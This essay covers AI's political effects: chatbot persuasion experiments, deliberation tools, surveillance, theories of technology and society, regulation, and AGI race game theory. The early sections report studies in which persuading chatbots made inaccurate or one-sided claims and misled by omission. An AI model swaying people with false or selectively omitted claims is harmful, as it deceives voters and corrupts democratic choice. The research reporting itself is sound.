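Audiences can't be relied on to demand accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Rand also points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

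AI models can also be less accurate when arguing for one political side than for another. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing candidates.

### From an experiment to an election

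The effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, and those in the 2026 study typically spent 14 minutes on each political conversation. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. The chatbot would also have to reach voters through apps and websites that may block it, and the other side would be trying to persuade them too. An effect that mostly fades within months would matter only if the conversation took place close to polling day.

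One of these obstacles, that people could learn to ignore arguments they know come from a machine, may be weaker than it looks. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still changed their ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The effect could also be larger than in the experiments, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. They return to the same assistant many times, often for information rather than argument, and may trust it more than they would a campaign. Nobody yet knows whether the effect keeps growing with repeated conversations or levels off after the first few.

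The number of votes an AI system can change depends heavily on its reach, as a rough calculation shows. If a campaign contacts a million voters, 3 per cent of them have a full conversation with its chatbot, and 2 in every 100 of those change their vote, the campaign gains 600 votes. If half of the million use a personal assistant that leans slightly towards one party, and only 2 in every 1,000 of those users change their vote, that party gains 1,000 votes, although the assistant is only a tenth as persuasive as the campaign's chatbot.

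There is still little evidence from real campaigns about whether AI persuasion changes votes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. These reports show that campaigns think the method is worth trying. To measure its effect on votes, a campaign would have to send the AI messages to randomly chosen districts and compare the results with those in the other districts.

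Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with a chatbot that answered voters' questions about his programme, and won 154,638 votes. His party, Team Mirai, won one seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026, when it received 3.8 million votes, according to *Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI-driven candidates and parties. Candidates who promised to let an AI make the decisions did much worse. AI Steve in Britain got 179 votes and came last, and VIC, which ran for mayor in an American city through a human stand-in, got 327. Voters may prefer a politician who uses AI to a machine that replaces one, but Team Mirai could have succeeded for many other reasons.

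### Using AI to help citizens decide

AI can also help people reach decisions together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. The members rank and criticise them, and the system revises the top-ranked one.

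More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's advantage was modest, but it could serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators could not do cheaply. The experiments did not test whether a government would act on what the groups agreed.

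Another proposal is to give each citizen a software agent that predicts how they would vote on questions they have no time to study. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* tested this with people's choices among policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices better than assuming that each person supports every proposal of the candidate closest to their politics. They also made small samples of voters more representative of the whole group. But even an agent that usually predicts correctly will sometimes be wrong, and the citizen may never notice. Whoever supplied the agents could also bias many votes at once.

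Simpler tools only inform voters. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) presents free instructions that turn an ordinary chatbot into a guide to the candidates, covering their integrity and leadership as well as their policies. There is some evidence that chatbots can inform voters effectively. Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

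### Does AI favour dictators or whoever is in power?

Surveillance helps governments much more than it helps their opponents. Protesters can film the police, but they cannot put cameras on every street or match faces against a national register. Elected governments and dictatorships both have this technical advantage, but they differ in whether courts, journalists and voters can stop them from using it against their opponents. This fits the finding that elections got worse after purchases of surveillance AI in autocracies and weak democracies, but not in mature democracies.

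Persuasion is less one-sided, because challengers can use it too. In the British experiments, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a second model to choose the best of 12 possible replies. A small party could afford this setup. A richer party could reach more people with it, but richer parties already have an advantage in campaigning.

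A dictator can prevent this competition by blocking foreign chatbots and deciding what domestic ones may discuss. The same technology can serve opposite ends depending on who controls it, as radio in Germany served first the Weimar Republic and then the Nazis.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the regime claim, that AI has probably made existing dictatorships somewhat harder to challenge. There is no sign that it has turned a mature democracy into a dictatorship. Weak democracies face the greatest risk, because their governments already have some power to silence opponents and may still lose the next election. But the surveillance data are at least five years old, and the mature democracies they cover had strong courts and a free press when they bought surveillance systems. A government that first weakened the courts and the press could use the same cameras the way a dictatorship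 does.

Mature democracies may be more exposed through the AI assistants their citizens use every day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in an election depend on the same few AI companies, those companies could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. A government that can pressure the companies could do the same without banning a newspaper or arresting anyone, and voters who cannot tell true claims from false ones would be unlikely to notice.

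## Whether technology shapes institutions or institutions shape technology

Elections got worse in weak democracies after they bought Chinese surveillance AI, but not in mature democracies that bought it. This suggests that a country's institutions determine what effect a technology has there. But technology may also determine which institutions survive. Scholars have debated this since the nineteenth century, mostly using mills, guns and bicycles as examples, and the debate bears on how much choice anyone has about AI.

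### Neutral tools and Marx's mills

The simplest position is that technology is a neutral tool. David Sarnoff, who ran the Radio Corporation of America, argued in the 1950s that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. This is plainly true of a hammer, but less obviously true of a motorway, which changes where people live regardless of what any one driver intends.

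Karl Marx came close to technological determinism, the view that technology shapes institutions, when he wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. The hand-mill was a poor example, because the sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites evidence that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills so they could charge peasants for using a central water-mill. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans confiscated his tenants' hand-mills and paved a floor with the stones, which rebels dug up half a century later.

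In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) tried to save what was sound in Marx's idea by asking whether inventions come in a fixed order and whether each stage of technology brings a particular kind of society.

Robert Heilbroner thought inventions come in a rough order, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, and nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700. James Watt could not make his steam engine work well until somebody could produce a large, accurate iron cylinder, which took a metalworking industry and the capital to build one.

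Heilbroner was more cautious about how far technology shapes society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who come to one place and keep fixed hours, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the United States and no capitalists. He expected the computer to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but would not predict whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. He called this view "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James. He also thought that machines seem to drive history mainly when invention is fast and governments have barely begun to control it.

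In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for any method people adopt because it is the most efficient, including methods of advertising and administration. He argued that if people always take the most efficient method, they are not really choosing.

### What a design can settle

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Winner (1986, first published 1980), rejects the view that technologies are neutral tools, because designers often settle who will gain from a technology before anyone uses it. In one of his examples, the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in the 1880s that made worse castings at a higher cost. By the time he abandoned them three years later, he had used them to replace the skilled workers who ran the local union, and the union no longer existed.

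A technology can reshape an industry without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Winner's most famous example is also his weakest. Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, supposedly made some 200 bridges on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away from Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernard Joerges challenged the story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), noting that the rules already barred buses from the parkways, that low bridges were common on such roads, and that people without cars could reach the beach by other routes. The planning historian Thomas Campanella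 later measured the bridges on one of Moses's parkways and found them more than a foot lower, on average, than those on similar roads nearby. So Moses may well have had the motive, but the rule would have kept buses out at any bridge height. The low bridges could still make the exclusion more permanent, since a later official can repeal a rule far more easily than raise 200 bridges.

You On AI Field Guide's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* compares the bridges to AI models' prices, training data and terms of access, which also restrict people without guards or signs. The comparison holds only in part, because a company can change its terms overnight, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in an evening.

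Winner also asked whether some technologies bring a particular politics with them however people design them. He separated technologies that require certain arrangements of power from those that are only compatible with them. Solar panels suit local self-government but don't require it. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command whoever owns it, but only over the people who handle it. The United States, Britain and France have had nuclear weapons for decades and remained democracies. Winner worried that habits of command might spread from such systems to the rest of society.

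### Bicycles and power stations

Later researchers studied in detail how people developed particular machines. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said they found only people with interests and ideas making decisions, not a driving force called "technology". Their approach is known as the social shaping of technology.

The classic study is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1984 account of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and risky, while many women and older men considered it merely dangerous. Engineers tried many designs for these different groups. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists saw no need for it until riders who used it started winning. By the end of the century, the low "safety" bicycle had replaced the high-wheeler, and its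 shape seemed obvious. Differing tastes had kept several designs in use for years, but the choice narrowed quickly once riders could see which was faster.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that the balance between society and technology changes as a system ages. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London. One company came to dominate in Chicago, while London had dozens of small suppliers with different voltages and frequencies, largely because local authorities guarded their independence. Politics shaped the young systems. Later, each system had what Hughes called momentum, because its power stations were already built and its trained engineers, investors and customers had reasons to keep it as it was.

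Parts of AI are still young in Hughes's sense, because a developer can retrain a model to behave differently within months. But the owners of a new data centre and the power station that supplies it will want to keep both in use for decades.

### Inevitable technologies and inevitable effects

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it was bound to appear or that its effects were bound to follow, and either claim can be true without the other.

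| | People can still choose the effects | The effects follow from the technology |
|---|---|---|
| **People could have done without the technology** | Pinch and Bijker on the bicycle | Denis Hayes on nuclear power |
| **The technology was bound to come** | Heilbroner on who would rule in the computer age | Marx on the mills |

Hayes, an environmentalist whom Winner quotes, warned in the 1970s that more nuclear power must lead society towards authoritarianism. He wanted people to refuse it, which assumes that they had a choice. France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power and is still a democracy, so he was probably wrong about nuclear power's political effects.

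With AI, the no-choice claim is about whether anyone can avoid the technology, and the regime claim is about its effects. Politicians often combine a dire prediction with a call to act, and such a warning is useful only if people can still prevent what it predicts. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses one example, an October 2025 video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders entitled "AI could wipe out the working class".

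Dotson (2015) treats the belief that a technology is unavoidable as a political problem in itself. Citizens who hold it have little reason to debate whether they want the technology. Governments can also make the belief come true, since two rivals who are each sure the other will build AGI will probably both try to build it.

### How free choices can lead to a forced result

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe argued that the determinists and their critics could both be right, because they were looking at different scales. His argument goes roughly like this:

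1. People in each society choose which technologies to use, and how.
2. Some of their choices make a society richer or stronger in war.
3. Societies that chose differently lose land, trade or people to the stronger ones, or copy them to avoid it.
4. Eventually most of the surviving societies use what wins, whether or not anyone likes the result.

A historian who studies a single decade can find people making real choices, even though a comparison of whole centuries shows a trend that nobody chose.

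A small growth advantage can eventually give the societies that adopt a technology most of the world's output, if the advantage lasts. Suppose that societies with a tenth of the world's output adopt a new technology and grow by 2 per cent a year, while the rest refuse it and grow by 1 per cent. Even if no society switches, the adopters have 23 per cent of world output after 100 years, 68 per cent after 300 and 94 per cent after 500. If AI raised the adopters' growth to 12 per cent and the others grew by 2 per cent, the adopters would pass 90 per cent within 50 years.

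The winning technology need not make people better off. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gives the example of farming, which probably left the median person less healthy for thousands of years. It spread anyway because farmers could feed many more people on the same land than hunters could.

Some critics of the AI industry object that calling AGI inevitable stops citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of what they can change, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out. He now works at Google DeepMind, and a theory in which competition leaves little choice is convenient for a company trying to build AGI, but he published the theory six years before joining.

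### When competition decides

Competition should determine the outcome when a technology gives a large advantage that nothing else can supply, losing has severe consequences, and there is time for the losers to disappear or copy the winners. It should determine very little when a choice doesn't affect wealth or war. The design of bicycles has little effect on either, so Dafoe would also expect people to have a lot of choice in the case Pinch and Bijker studied.

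Isolation also weakens the pressure. Japan, at peace and largely closed to foreigners from the 1630s, let its gun-making stagnate for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

Theories of this kind risk being circular if the only evidence that a technology was superior is that its users survived. A better test is whether countries adopt technology faster when they face more competition. *Technological Change and the International System* examines more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries took up twenty key technologies between 1820 and 2009. Countries adopted them faster when several states shared power than when a few dominated, apparently because leaders feared that rivals would attack or coerce them. This supports Dafoe's theory and also means that the pressure to adopt varies over time.

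Institutions compete too. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argues that territorial states outlasted rivals such as the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns, partly because their single sovereign could impose uniform weights and measures. This made trade easier, and trade helped pay for war. In this case the institution came first and helped determine who could afford weapons.

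The number of competitors matters a great deal for AI. Hundreds of European princes could never have agreed to give up cannon, but only the United States and China can now compete near the frontier of AI, and two governments can at least try to negotiate. Other countries have less choice, because they have to adapt to whatever those two do. But conquest has been rare since 1945, so a country that adopts AI slowly may become poorer and more dependent without disappearing.

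### Stirrups and guns

Lynn White's *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) contains the best-known attempt to trace a political system to one device. White thought that stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century. Stirrups braced a rider's feet, so he could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the full weight of the horse. Such riders needed costly horses, armour and years of training. The Frankish leader Charles Martel therefore seized land from the Church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback. According to White, feudalism began with this exchange of land for service.

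The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton disputed nearly every step of this argument. *Technological determinism* quotes their complaint about White's "scanty evidence" and their view that English and Norman ways of fighting were not so different in the eleventh century. The comparison mattered because the English also had stirrups but usually fought on foot, so White had to argue that they had not understood what stirrups made possible. The historian Bernard Bachrach added that few Frankish graves of the period contain stirrups and that Martel's wars consisted largely of sieges, in which a mounted charge is of little use.

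White was less of a determinist than his critics suggested. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Dafoe replied in the interview that military and economic competition forces us through the door. The stirrup is a poor example of this, since nobody has shown that it gave the Franks a decisive advantage. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing.

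Gunpowder is a much better case for testing whether technology shapes institutions, because many states faced the same weapon at once. By the late fifteenth century, cannon could break tall medieval walls. Towns built low, thick fortresses, so a besieger needed a large army for months. Rulers had to find far more money, so they raised taxes and hired officials to collect them. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

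Poland's nobles would not pay for a large standing army, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves. Competition eliminated states that could not pay for armies, but the survivors did not all adopt the same kind of government. French kings ruled and taxed without calling the Estates-General, the national assembly, from 1614 to 1789. In Britain Parliament voted the taxes, and by the 1780s the state was collecting a considerably larger share of national income than the French crown was.

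The link between military threats and taxes also changed later, with the same kind of threat leading to different results under different institutions. According to *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), democracies with strong allies responded to military pressure after 1945 by cutting taxes in the short term and spending more on social programmes, and raised taxes only in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once but failed to build lasting tax systems.

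### Printing and the Reformation

A century before Martin Luther, the Czech preacher Jan Hus attacked many of the same abuses in the Church. He died at the stake in 1415, and his movement survived in Bohemia but spread little beyond it. Luther had the printing press, and printers across Germany sold his pamphlets within weeks after he wrote them.

In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that having a printing press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Cities with presses were also richer and had more readers, so he used a city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg invented his press, to isolate the effect of printing. This method works only if distance from Mainz did not affect religion in some other way, which is hard to rule out.

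But printing did not make the Reformation inevitable. Venice was the largest printing centre in Europe around 1500 and stayed Catholic. Gutenberg's own workshop printed indulgences, the Church's certificates of reduced punishment for sins, which Luther later attacked. Luther survived partly because the ruler of Saxony protected him, and from 1555 most German princes could decide whether their territory would be Catholic or Lutheran. The press let a local protest become a mass movement, but political boundaries strongly influenced where it lasted.

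### Radio in Germany

German radio provides an unusually clear test of the view that technology is a neutral tool, because political control of it changed suddenly while the transmitters stayed in place. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with good and bad reception before and after the change.

German radio stations mostly avoided politics until 1929, when the Weimar government began to broadcast news that favoured itself. It kept the Nazis off the air almost entirely. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete.

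Places with more radio listeners might have voted differently anyway, for example because they were richer. Adena and colleagues therefore estimated the signal strength in each place from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain in between. Then they tested whether the Nazi vote changed differently where reception was better.

While the Weimar government controlled radio news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with radio. In the campaign of early 1933, radio helped the Nazis instead. A lasting difference between places with good and poor radio coverage could explain one of these results, but hardly both.

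Before the Nazis took power, radio slowed their rise but did not stop it. Their share of the national vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.3 per cent in 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, as unemployment soared. Once in power, they used radio to recruit party members, and their broadcasts led more ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Even with the same transmitters, owner and message, the effect of Nazi radio also depended on what listeners already believed. The broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, which Adena and colleagues judged partly from attacks on Jews in the Middle Ages. Where anti-Semitism had been weak, the broadcasts backfired.

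All this favours the neutral-tool view, though broadcasting does suit central control better than the telephone, because it lets a few people address millions who cannot answer. The Weimar Republic brought its radio stations fully under state control in 1932, and Hitler inherited the system a few months later. A democracy that took control of AI assistants to protect its citizens from extremists would likewise risk extremists inheriting that control.

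### Orwell's rule and the cost of AI

Two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Because the atom bomb took an enormous industrial effort to build, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world among themselves, unable to conquer one another and impossible to overthrow from below.

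Orwell was right about the stand-off between nuclear powers, but too pessimistic about subject peoples. Most European colonies became independent within thirty years, some after long wars against armies with tanks and bombers. His rule partly explains this, since the rebels fought with rifles and their opponents could not sensibly use atom bombs against them. It is less good at explaining forms of government. Prussian kings and Russian tsars armed their soldiers with muskets, just as American rebels used them, and democracy in the West outlasted the age of the bomber. Orwell allowed for exceptions, but there are so many that his rule is a loose tendency at best.

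AI fits neither Orwell's rule nor Horowitz's theory of military innovation well, because training, copying and running a model take very different amounts of resources. Training a frontier model is a large industrial project, like building a battleship, while open-weight models can be copied and handed out like rifles. The hardware needed to run a model ranges from very little for one copy to data centres for a million.

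The task determines which cost matters. A small group may need only one copy of a good model to find a flaw in a government's software, but watching a whole population takes enormous numbers of copies. If rebels with 100 chips and a government with a million run the same free model, the government can do 10,000 times as much work with it. Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A government with a better model may be able to counter anything a free one can do.

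Cheap rifles also helped ordinary people because each rifle needed someone to carry it, and ordinary people were in the majority. A drone that flies itself could cost as little as a rifle and still favour whoever can buy the most drones. If AI removes the need for soldiers, cheap weapons may no longer favour democracy.

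## How far governments can direct AI

Competition limits which technologies a country can safely refuse, but governments have often changed what inventors work on and what companies sell. They fund research, buy products, and tax, license or ban technologies. Economists have measured how these methods affected older technologies, which gives a rough idea of how the same methods could affect AI.

### Paying for inventions

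Companies neglect some research, usually because rivals could copy the results, and governments fund it instead. During the Second World War the United States spent about half a billion dollars on radar, penicillin and other urgent work through a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions that came out of this spending. Places and fields that received a lot of the money pulled ahead in patents after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, though the agency closed in 1947. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the fields funded during the war.

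Public money can also attract private money. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that when governments in rich countries spent 10 per cent more on research in an industry, companies there raised their own spending by 5 to 6 per cent.

Public funding for AI is small compared with private investment. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, an essay by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm in The New Atlantis, mentions a US grant of $140 million in 2023 for seven AI research institutes. American private investment in AI has since passed $100 billion in a year. A government could still greatly influence work that companies neglect, such as independent safety tests.

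A government can also be a technology's first customer. In the early 1960s the US military and space programme wanted small, light electronics and would pay prices nobody else would. In 1962, according to the economist John Tilton, the government bought all the integrated circuits that American firms sold, at about $50 each. By 1968 its share was 37 per cent and the average price was $2.33. Prices would probably have fallen anyway, but the early orders kept the industry going while chips were too expensive for ordinary companies. AI developers already have an enormous commercial market, so a government has less influence over them as a customer.

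### Taxes, lawsuits and licences

Taxes can change which inventions are worth making. Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied patents from car makers and their suppliers, and found that a 10 per cent higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with roughly 10 per cent more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and fewer for ordinary engines. A government could similarly tax AI that replaces workers and exempt AI that helps them. This would be harder to apply than a tax on petrol, which can be measured by the litre, because the same AI model may help one employee and replace another.

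Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so they have a reason to prevent it even if no regulator has thought of it. But it can also fall on companies that aren't at fault. Around 1990, American patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for such implants fell by about a third compared with those for other medical devices. Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers in 1998. A badly drafted AI liability law might likewise drive away firms that supply a harmless component.

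Licensing requires a company to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product. American drug law shows both the benefit and the drawback. In 1960 the federal drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but only a few in the United States. In 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs then fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. Some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless, and the law doesn't explain the whole decline, because other countries saw one too.

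Bans can work even on an established product. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer ones to switch. It also helped that companies could make substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas nobody has a substitute for advanced AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

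In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with all these methods. Early on, a government can change a technology cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons in the late 1920s as safe replacements for poisonous refrigerants, and nobody suspected until 1974 that these gases damage the ozone layer.

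The European Union faced the first half of the dilemma when it drafted its AI Act in 2021. The draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but left out general-purpose AI. Doezema and Frahm report that this was partly because large technology companies lobbied for the omission. ChatGPT came out the next year, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised governments to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct easily. A hospital that followed his advice would keep a second AI supplier and enough staff to manage without AI. The advice also counts against publishing the weights of a very capable model, since nobody can recall them. However, open weights are valuable to a country that fears losing access to American AI because nobody can recall them.

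A newer proposal is to write rules now that take effect only when AI reaches a certain level of capability. In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Kriti Upadhyaya (2026) suggests that the United States and India define capability thresholds that would trigger strict safety tests and limits on sensitive uses. Governments would not have to predict when a danger will arrive, but they would still need tests that detect it and the will to enforce the rules when a lot of money depends on ignoring them.

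Doezema and Frahm reject the idea that governments are struggling to catch up with a technology beyond their control. Governments have published AI strategies since at least 2017, paid for research and given companies tax breaks to increase the use of AI. Doezema and Frahm are right that governments helped create the situation they now complain about. But a government that pays for a technology may know as little about its later effects as anyone else. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, the British think tank IPPR concludes that governments should choose what they want AI to do for the public, and calls their policies so far too timid.

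### Technologies that states have restrained

| What states limited | Gain from breaking the limit | Can outsiders detect it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere (1963 treaty) | Small, since states could test underground | Yes, from far away | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain complied; France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980 |
| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Doubtful, since germs are hard to aim | Rarely | Most states complied; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
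| Cloning of people (national bans, mostly since 1997) | Almost none | Sometimes | No confirmed case |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning (rules of 1930 and 1936) | Large | Yes | The rules collapsed in the Second World War |

The test ban lasted because it required little of the nuclear powers and any cheating would have been obvious. They kept their weapons and went on testing underground, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

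The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

A government can ban human cloning without losing a war or a market as a result. A scientist may still break such a ban. In a similar case in China in 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. He went to prison for it, but no country had to copy his work to keep up.

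The submarine rules failed even though everyone could see ships being sunk. An island nation at war depends on its merchant ships, so the gain from attacking them was too large. The United States had accepted the rules, but its navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Advanced AI as a whole looks more like the submarine than like cloning, because a state could expect to gain a great deal by breaking a ban. Some narrower limits look more like the test ban. A state would give up little by promising that no AI may launch nuclear weapons, though outsiders could hardly check that it kept the promise. It would give up more by limiting the largest training runs, but that limit would be easier to verify, since these runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and few companies can attempt them. Inspection would become harder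 as developers learned to get the same results from less computing power, and it would not help control a model whose weights were already public.

### The race as a game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game of two countries racing to AGI can also show how much the countries would need to trust each other. The figures are one country's payoffs and differ slightly from those in the original game.

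| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1. Now suppose that a country racing alone neglects safety so much that the risk of an accident lowers its payoff from 4 to 2. Holding back is now better if the rival also holds back (3 rather than 2), so neither state has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. Mutual racing is stable too, because a state that holds back alone gets 0 rather than 1.

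The result then depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is more than one half. If the accident risk lowered the payoff for racing alone to 1, q would only need to be more than one third. The more dangerous a reckless race is, the less the states need to trust each other, provided both understand the danger.

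Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, worked out the general condition. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country still wins against one that rushes, and c the damage that rushing does to both. Rushing while the rival is careful pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

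With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, rushing is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 points before counting the damage. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, but restraint can last if c is 3. This suggests that sharing the benefits of AGI, for example, would make restraint easier by raising B. Better security against theft might also help by raising x, since a hasty rival would find it harder to steal a careful country's work.

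In this model, both countries face the full damage if either one rushes, so a country gains nothing by being careful when its rival is already rushing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two rushing countries might be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second country's rushing added more than 2 points of damage, that country would do better to be careful even if its rival rushed.

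They also let the race run for many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. If c is 1, a country that rushes alone still expects to be one point better off when AGI comes. Both countries can still hold back if careful development earns them more points in the meantime, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development must earn at least 0.11 points more per round than rushing. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least a full point more. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while both sides think AGI is some way off.

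RAND's newer study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. In its model, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

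Both studies conclude that a shared danger could make cooperation possible, but neither can measure how large the danger is. Abraham and colleagues add that both governments have to believe the danger is real, know that the other believes it too, and be able to check what the other is doing. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of rivals restraining themselves, but the Soviet Union kept making anthrax weapons at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk after joining the convention, which better supports their point about checking.

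### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, which improved the prospects for diplomacy, according to CNAS (2026). In September, officials from both countries held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

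The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that two days before Trump and Xi next met, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange may be the most useful part, because governments that test for the same dangers are more likely to agree on how serious they are.

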